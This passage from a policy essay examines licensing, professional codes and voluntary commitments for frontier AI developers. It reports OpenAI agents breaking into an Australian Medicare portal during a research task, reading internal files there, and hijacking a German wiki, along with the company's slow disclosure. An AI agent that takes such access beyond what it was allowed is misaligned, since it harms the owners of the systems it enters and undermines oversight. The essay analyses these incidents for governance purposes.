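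Her reply works for much ordinary AI development. An examiner could ask how to test a diagnostic model that will run on a different hospital's scanners, and could mark the answer with some confidence. It works less well for the most capable models. Nobody has a settled method for establishing that an AI agent will stay within its instructions throughout a long task, so an exam could test only whether candidates knew the current methods and their limits. The task force said that a licensing exam typically takes three years to update. By then, many of those methods would be out of date. Continuing training could cover recent techniques, while the exam covered statistics, experimental design and the duty to keep records.

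An easy licensing exam would exclude few unsafe developers, while a hard one would make engineers scarcer in a field already short of them. The task force thought the public would not accept a licence that kept many people out of an occupation with unmet demand. A degree requirement could also exclude the many competent programmers who have no computing degree.

Sharma accepts that professions sometimes use licences to keep competitors out. On average, American states require about ten times as many days of training from cosmetologists as from emergency medical technicians. Her remedies are lay members on the board, public disciplinary proceedings and enforcement of competition law. She also argues that a licence for individuals favours small companies more than a licence for companies or models would, because engineers could take it with them when they left to start a business.

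Insurance costs would partly offset that advantage. The task force reported malpractice premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions. At that price, a start-up with 20 licensed engineers would pay $1 million a year, which could be a large part of its budget. The same bill would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

### Work that moves abroad

Companies could also avoid a licence by training their models in another country. Opponents of the Texas scheme predicted that it would drive companies out of the state, and no evidence of this had emerged by 2002. But the scheme did not apply to most company employees, so employers had little reason to leave. A compulsory licence for AI engineers would give AI companies more reason to move.

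The law could apply where customers use a model, regardless of where it was trained. Texas has a similar rule for engineers, who need a Texas licence to work on a project in the state even if they are somewhere else. A country could require a licensed person to approve each AI product that a company sold there, and the company would have to comply or give up the market. This would work for a large business with paying customers, but not for a model that people can download free from an anonymous developer abroad. It would also come too late to prevent accidents during training.

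### Who answers for a team's work

Dozens or hundreds of people may work on a large AI model. The task force asked which members of a software team would need a licence. It listed designers, coders, testers, project managers and others, but could not find a sensible place to end the list. Some critics say that the company's board and executives, rather than any of these people, make the important decisions.

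Engineering already has a way of assigning responsibility for a team's work. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to the design and later argued that a colleague was responsible for that part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected the argument and held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for every element of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making the person who gives final approval to a product responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

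Many people could then work on a model without a licence if they worked under someone who had one. American engineering boards call this person's role "responsible charge". In North Carolina, an engineer in responsible charge must directly control and supervise the work and have full professional knowledge of it. The engineer must also have the authority to change or reject the work, both during the project and at the end, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

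The rule solves the problem of large teams if the person who signs really has that authority. An executive who can approve a release over the engineers' objections may not know enough to judge it. A senior engineer who signs on the executive's instructions would understand the system but could not block its release, and would mainly serve to take the blame. Sharma replies that boards and executives depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible, as hospital managers depend on doctors. That gives engineers influence, but hospital managers are also bound by a law that reserves medical decisions for doctors. An AI law would need to give the engineer in responsible charge a similar power to block a release, or require the executive who makes the decision to hold the licence.

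### When an AI system writes the code

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own measurement, and people may still decide what to build and whether to accept the result. But a licence for human engineers would no longer directly cover most of the writing of code at Anthropic.

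Responsible charge does not require engineers to do the work themselves. They have long answered for drawings and calculations by unlicensed assistants, and in principle they could answer for Claude's code in the same way. The difficulty is the amount. If AI writes a share *a* of the code, then for every line that a person writes there are

*a* / (1 − *a*)

lines that an AI system wrote. At 80% there are four such lines, at 95% there are 19, and at 99% there are 99. An engineer can perhaps read four lines carefully for each one they write, but not 99.

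NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which an engineer used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents and reviewed the design "at a high level". The board welcomes such tools as long as the engineering remains professional. Such a review would be hard to reconcile with North Carolina's requirement of full professional knowledge, since an engineer who has only skimmed a design may be unable to explain a particular choice in it.

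A company could keep to the full requirement by merging only as much AI-written code as licensed engineers could properly review, but it would lose much of the speed that makes the tools attractive. Alternatively, the profession could relax the requirement and expect the engineer to know how the company checked the code, but not every part of the code itself. The surveyors' AI standard similarly lets firms check random samples of high-volume outputs.

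Sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If one code change in 100 contains a serious fault, a random sample of 100 changes has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty change. If the fault occurs in one change in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. In either case, the reviewer would still have to recognise the fault. The engineer could also examine all of the riskiest code, such as the parts that control what an AI agent can access. Automated tests would help too, but they would help less if the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests, because it could make the same mistake in each.

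An engineer who read every line of the code would still not fully understand the AI model it produces. Training determines the model's behaviour through a process that its developers only partly understand, and this was already true when people wrote all the code. An engineer in responsible charge of a bridge can certify that it will carry a stated load. For a new AI model, an engineer could honestly certify which tests the company ran, the results and which risks remained untested, but could not give the same assurance about how the model will behave.

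## Whether the three tiers fit frontier AI companies

A licensed engineer could certify which tests a company ran on a model, but the company would still decide how much testing to pay for, when to release the model and whom to tell if something went wrong. A code for those decisions has to bind the company. RICS and the British audit regulators have codes that bind firms, and the many firms they regulate need or value their registration, but the few frontier developers have no such registration to lose.

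### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The best-known argument against relying on professional-style principles for AI compares AI development with medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, noted that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of AI ethics. Many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. He warned against taking comfort from this, because he thought the principles worked in medicine due to institutions and habits that AI development lacked.

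Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the patient's interests before their own. AI developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders, and they have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests must come first. This is still largely true in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, which is a broader duty than the one Mittelstadt described. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot use it to sue.

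Medicine also has a long professional history in which terrible failures led to specific rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American research ethics rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. Mittelstadt saw no comparable turning point in AI. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into government websites. These events may become such a turning point, but so far they have led to more promises than rules. People are still drafting the kind of oath for AI that medicine has had for centuries. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, on a University of Oxford website, is a public draft.

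AI development has made more progress on methods. Medicine uses ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases to work out what a principle requires of a particular doctor. Mittelstadt found no proven equivalent in commercial AI development, and said the design methods of the time could not "inject" a value into a system. Frontier developers now test models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and decide in advance which results should trigger stronger safeguards. They can also train a model on written principles, as Anthropic does with Claude. These methods don't make a model's behaviour certain, and the tests don't settle how much risk is acceptable or who may accept it for everyone else. People can now agree on "adequate safeguards" and mean different things by it, as they could with "fairness" in 2019.

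Mittelstadt's last point concerned accountability. He cited a meta-analysis that found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Legislators have since imposed duties on frontier AI developers, notably in California and the European Union, but no professional body can discipline these companies.

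He thought AI developers would struggle to agree on specific norms because they came from many backgrounds and built systems for every kind of use. Frontier developers should find it easier to agree on detailed requirements, because they are few and build similar general-purpose systems by similar methods. But it has become harder to trace a failure to one person's decision, which was another difficulty he raised.

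The comparison is also limited because Mittelstadt shows that medicine has four advantages, but not that a profession needs all four. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors' interests don't naturally align with those of the investors who rely on those accounts. The law gives auditors duties anyway, and inspectors read their files. Strong accountability can therefore make up for some of the missing common purpose. The four advantages are not sufficient either, since British medicine had them all while Harold Shipman was killing his patients.

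Mittelstadt still saw a role for professional regulation in AI. He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to cover organisations, because a focus on unethical individuals distracts from unethical business models.

### Ten principles from Dumfries House

The top tier for companies is the easiest to fill. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, published the Dumfries House Principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The foundation then ran confidential discussions on the text. The ten principles, in shortened form and in the order given by Infobae's *Google,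 Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026), are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain responsible when the stakes are highest.
6. These principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
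7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.
9. AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

The first is a claim about AI, so nobody could breach it. The second, fourth, fifth and seventh are most relevant to how a frontier developer behaves. The full text is more specific in places. According to The National, it says developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV says developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". According to Infobae, the text also acknowledges that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement.

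The Ditchley Foundation says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and that it hopes to set out values and limits against which people can judge later choices. By the tests that separate the tiers of a professional code, the document is a set of principles with no body to maintain or enforce it. It uses some strong verbs, but the foundation has announced no procedure for amending the text, no way to complain about a breach and no penalty.

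It is also unclear whether any company has accepted the principles as its own. The foundation lists "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and says they contributed to the work. Its list does not name Meta or xAI. Press reports describe the companies' role in different ways:

- Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) has the guidelines "developed with" the companies.
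- LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* has leading firms agreeing to them.
- LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies "signatories", citing the BBC, but adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are.
- Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that they have no list of signatories.

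The foundation's wording supports only the claim that people from these companies took part. A participant may have argued against a passage and lost, and the King mentioned "disagreement" in his speech. A company that signed could be accused of breaking its word, but one that only sent a policy executive to the discussions can say it made no commitment.

Several people at the launch wanted more detail to follow. The King hoped that the principles would help people "translate principle into practice". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the foundation's announcement that this would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, which a mandatory standard could specify.

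### Why a safety framework is not a professional standard

Frontier developers already have documents that look like a second tier. A company's safety framework typically lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, the results that would cause concern and the safeguards it would then apply. These details are much more specific than "prudence at the frontier". But each company writes its own framework, decides whether it has complied and can change the text.

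Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what a model could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

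Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and that a company might be unable to meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

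These reasons are plausible, and the company published the change. It might have promised less in 2023 if it had known it could never revise the promise. But a surveying firm that thinks its competitors are cutting corners still has to keep the written record that RICS requires. It can object when RICS consults on the rule, or give up its registration, but it cannot remove the requirement. The people who amend a professional standard may belong to the profession, but no single firm controls the amendment.

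Anthropic's argument about competitors is a good argument for a real second tier. A promise to pause puts a company at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals have not made the same promise. If all frontier developers had the same duty, and an outside body could enforce it, the disadvantage would be much smaller. A common standard would also stop the same test result from triggering stronger safeguards at one company and none at another.

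### Technical guidance from industry and government

The third tier has more content than the second. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes reports on topics such as assessing a model's dangerous abilities, setting risk thresholds and choosing safeguards. A company can use these reports instead of inventing its own methods, and outsiders can see from them roughly what the members regard as good practice. A member does not lose its place in the forum simply for using a different method.

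The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers broader advice, all of it voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 companion document on generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions. NIST has also drafted guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models, which covers work from planning before a model exists to dealing with misuse after release.

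An actuary who ignores guidance on checking work must still meet a binding standard, but a frontier developer that ignores guidance from NIST or the forum usually has no comparable standard to meet unless a statute or contract imposes one. A court might use the guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but only after someone has been harmed and has sued.

The guidance also includes little about what a company owes outsiders when its system does damage. Members of the forum signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, but this doesn't help a victim outside the forum. NIST's 2024 document on generative AI recommends disclosing incidents but notes that no formal channels existed for reporting them.

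### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

The agent was internal, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server.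 The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

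OpenAI knew of the break-in no later than 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days from that date to tell anyone in the Australian government. During those 29 days, it was already being criticised for staying silent about another incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, reported that the company had failed to disclose how a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI responded that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency around unintended AI*. On 5 September, five days before the Medicare email, OpenAI promised a reporting framework in the coming weeks, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report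 AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

The missing standard was a real problem, but OpenAI did not need one to know that the owner of a hacked website would want to be told about the hack. The table uses invented wording to show how a code might express the duty in each tier.

| Tier | The duty of disclosure | What it would have settled | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must be honest and prompt with anyone its systems may have harmed. | OpenAI had to tell Services Australia. | How soon, how, and how certain it had to be first |
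| Mandatory standard | Within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that its AI system entered another organisation's system without permission, a developer must notify that organisation and obtain an acknowledgement. | The email was weeks late, and an unread email was not enough. | How soon OpenAI should have found the break-in |
| Guidance | Telephone the organisation's security team, copy in the national cybersecurity agency, and separate known facts from open questions. | How to reach the right people quickly | Whether OpenAI had to notify anyone at all |

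The principle would have been enough to judge the 29-day delay wrong, though OpenAI could have argued that it was being careful, since a company may reasonably want to confirm a break-in before it alarms a foreign government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave up that argument when he apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". These statements suggest that at least two frontier developers could accept a short deadline.

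The standard would settle what "prompt" means. If OpenAI had reasonable grounds by 12 August, its deadline would have been 15 August at the latest, and the email would have been at least 26 days late. The company would also have had to follow up when nobody replied. The example's 72-hour limit matches the time European data protection law normally gives companies to report a personal data breach to a regulator. That law might not have helped here even if it had applied in Australia, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached any personal information.

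But the standard would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, because its reporting deadline starts to run only when the company has grounds for belief. On its own, such a rule gives a company a reason not to look. A second requirement could fix this, for example by making developers review the activity of any agent with internet access within seven days. OpenAI would then have had to find the break-in by 26 June and report it by 29 June. Services Australia would have learned of it after ten days instead of 83.

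A strict rule could also produce too many reports. If one run in ten million looked suspicious, a company would have 100 cases to report for every billion runs. Recipients might not keep up, since Services Australia took a day and a half to notice one email. The standard would need a threshold for seriousness, and it should require the company to record why it decided that an event fell below it. The surveyors' AI standard doesn't require such a record for uses that a firm judges immaterial.

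Guidance would have helped most with OpenAI's email, which concerned a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for members of the public who find one. A company whose own agent has already exploited a vulnerability is in a different position from an outside researcher who notices one. Guidance could explain the difference and give a contact for each country. It could also change much faster than the standard as agencies reorganise and agents misbehave in new ways.

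OpenAI has separately promised clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents in tests that outside partners run on its models. A good internal process might have prevented most of the delay. But it would have the same weakness as Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI would set the deadline, decide whether it had met it and remain free to extend it.

### What carries over to a few large companies

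The three tiers help organise the rules even where no professional body exists. In the Medicare case, each tier covers a question that the other two leave open. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the professional model, particularly judgement by peers and the gradual build-up of cases, can be applied to frontier AI companies.

Having so few companies has some advantages. Inspectors could visit all of them every year, and drafters could discuss a proposed standard with every firm it would bind. Kaplow argues that detailed rules are worthwhile when people use them often. How often a rule is used depends on how many decisions it guides rather than how many companies it binds, and a company that reviews billions of agent runs makes a great many decisions. A detailed rule on disclosure could therefore be worth writing, instead of a general duty, even for five companies.

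Judging those companies would be harder. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has enough members to find an actuary with no interest in a case. With five frontier developers, an expert from the industry probably works for the accused company or a competitor, or owns shares in one. Former employees, academics and government testers could sit on a panel instead, but some would not know how the companies work now. The companies would also supply most of the evidence about what counts as normal practice, so a panel might accept a bad practice as normal because they all share it.

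Fast-changing knowledge is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a mandatory standard, because a new kind of model could make a test useless before the drafters had finished. But it hardly affects duties to tell owners that their systems have been hacked, to record what was tested or to name the person who approved a release. Drafters could put such duties in the second tier and leave testing methods in the third, as RICS did by confining its AI standard to conduct.

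Secrecy is more serious, because a complaints system depends on somebody noticing the misconduct, and outsiders cannot see much of what happens inside a frontier developer. Services Australia did not know it had grounds for complaint until OpenAI told it. Some secrecy is legitimate, since publishing details of an unrepaired weakness would help other attackers, and companies have to protect their models from theft. Confidential reports to a regulator and confidential inspections would preserve that secrecy, provided the companies could not choose what the inspectors saw.

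The strongest reason not to copy the professions is the severity of the possible harm, because professional discipline usually comes after the damage. That is tolerable when a surveyor misses a damp wall, since the client can claim compensation and expelling the surveyor protects the next client. Discipline after the fact would be a poor response to an AI system that helped somebody release a dangerous virus. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Infobae, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but said that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. For the worst risks, a code would need requirements that apply before a company trains or releases a model, and somebody with the power to stop the training or release.

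Under a code for individuals, an employee who knew about the Medicare break-in in August might have had a reason to insist on telling the Australian government. But only the company could send the notice or assign staff to review old runs.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for applying rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, much as financial regulators supervise a bank and not just each loan it makes. Many proposed laws instead apply to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training computation is an increasingly unreliable measure of what a model can do, since developers can also improve a model by giving it more computation when it is used. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, including how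 it protects its models and uses them internally.

The Medicare incident supports them on the last point. OpenAI had not released the model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in. The failures that followed were in monitoring, deciding what to report and contacting the right people, and no test of the model would have revealed them. A duty on the company would cover every agent it runs, including those built after the rule was written.

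Rules for companies have gaps too. A spending threshold doesn't cover a small developer that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying abilities from a larger model. A regulator that looks only at a company's procedures could approve tests that are well documented but inadequate. Some rules would therefore still have to apply to particular models, whatever the size of the company that built them. One example is a requirement to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons.

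## Voluntary commitments and how a public promise can be enforced

Since 2023, frontier developers have made public promises to governments. No organisation can expel a company for breaking one. Anyone who wants to enforce such a promise has to show a court or regulator with existing power over the company that breaking the promise also broke a law.

### Promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit

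In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders help test their models, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model). The promises covered only models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. O'Brien and Miller, who covered the launch, pointed out that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

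In October 2023 the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, published short guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and a separate code of conduct that expands on them with more specific actions. Both tiers are voluntary. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code. Readers can compare the companies' answers, but these are self-reported.

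At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder than confirming that the framework exists, which is easy. When Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026, nobody had the authority to rule on whether the change was consistent with the Seoul promise.

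### How well companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence.

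The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none scored more than two points out of three. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because even if the other five companies had all scored two out of three, the average would have been only 20.8%. The next weakest area, at 34.4%, was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they gave a government testing institute access to their models.

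A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security may sensibly keep the details private. This excuse is weaker for bounties, which work only if outsiders know about them.

The high scores also don't show how much of the companies' conduct the promises caused. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produced either and mostly got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but this also helps to sell the models.

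Vague wording also made the scoring uncertain. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the rest by discussion, but another team could reasonably have scored commitments such as "protecting children" differently. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as completion, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify what each company has done.

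### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the agreement's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and its subtitle as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some reports use the title, and others, such as Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, use the subtitle. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

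The companies accepted four layers of controls. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | Date | What the company should have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways | 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for introducing the controls |
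| | 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for them in place |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 | Formed the team |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Hired the auditor |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports | 31 January 2027 | Held a committee meeting to review compliance, though companies agreed only to "aim" for this |

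There is no known penalty for missing any of these dates. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". A company could also meet the December deadline before any audit begins, because it only has to hire an auditor by then.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It has fewer signatories, most of which train frontier models, and an outsider could in principle check whether a company has hired an auditor or convened a committee. But the signatories have not defined "robust" controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so one company could pay for a thorough examination and another for a brief review, and both could claim compliance.

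Public verification is still missing. In the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors and internal teams report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the findings. The signatories agreed to meet to develop common standards and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

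### Four legal routes

A broken promise can still have legal consequences. The table lists the main ways this can happen under American law, which matters most because all six signatories are American companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | The FTC, under Section 5 of the FTC Act; state attorneys general, and often consumers, under state laws | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices |
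| Misstatements to investors | The SEC; people who bought or sold the company's securities | The company misled investors about an important fact, knowingly or recklessly; private investors must also show reliance and a resulting loss |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | The promise was a binding term, and the company broke it; to win compensation, also a loss |
| Negligence | People whom the company's carelessness harmed | The company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |

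None of these routes enforces the accord itself. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January 2027, whether anyone can sue will depend on what else the company has said, to whom, and what happened as a result.

### Deceptive claims and the FTC inquiry

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the agency's finding that a juice company had deceived consumers by claiming its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease and other illnesses. The research the company had paid for was not strong enough to support the claims. Similarly, an AI company that advertised its safeguards as independently verified would need an audit thorough enough to support that claim.

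A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company may have made it sincerely and then failed to keep it. The FTC would have a better case if the company had never intended to hire an auditor, or if it kept citing the accord in its advertising after missing the date. The agency would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot for a child may care whether outsiders have tested it, but probably not when a board committee met.

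The penalty for a first deceptive claim is often mild. The FTC usually obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and it can seek large civil penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Under the order, Facebook had specific duties and a regulator that could punish a breach, as members of a professional body do.

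The FTC is investigating AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry on 30 September, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) indicated that it extended beyond those two. On 14 October the agency sent each of them a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, the FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and plans to make senior executives testify.

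The FTC requested marketing materials, so it may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But these demands come before any lawsuit and are not a finding that either company broke the law. As of early December 2026, there is no known complaint, settlement or penalty from the inquiry.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of ChatGPT, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI has responded that no system is perfect and that it has introduced protections such as parental controls. Florida had filed a separate suit in June, according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. The eight new cases are undecided. Because they concern what OpenAI told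 the public about a product, the states do not need to prove that it broke a commitment to the White House.

### Statements to investors

Investors have sued over codes of conduct before. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of business conduct, and the share price fell. A pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting the code while Hurd was breaking it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, holding that such a code is "inherently aspirational", so publishing one does not imply that everyone at the company follows it.

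Specific statements are riskier for a company. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors alleged that Massey had boasted about its safety record and published accident rates that were too low. In 2012 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true, and it later settled for $265 million. Massey's investors got much further than Hewlett-Packard's did.

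By this reasoning, "we are committed to robust controls" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, while "an outside auditor tested our controls in January and found no serious faults" is a claim of fact. If the second statement were false and the company knew it, investors might have a good case. They would also have to show that the truth lowered the value of their shares when it emerged.

Investor lawsuits work best against listed companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Courts can presume that investors in a widely traded share relied on the market price, and therefore on public statements that affected it. Investors in a private company usually have to prove that they personally relied on the statement.

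### Contracts and government purchases

A public promise is usually not a contract. After the September 11 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave NASA passenger records for a study of aviation security. Passengers sued because the airline's website said it would not share their information in this way. In *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004), a federal judge dismissed the claim. He held that the privacy statement was a general statement of policy, not a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it.

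Customers can avoid this problem by writing the promise into their contracts. A hospital that buys an AI system could require the supplier to have its controls audited every year and to report security incidents within 72 hours. The surveyors' AI standard already requires firms to send their suppliers written questions, and a firm with enough bargaining power could make the answers terms of the purchase. But if an AI agent breaks into someone's website, that person may have no contract with the developer.

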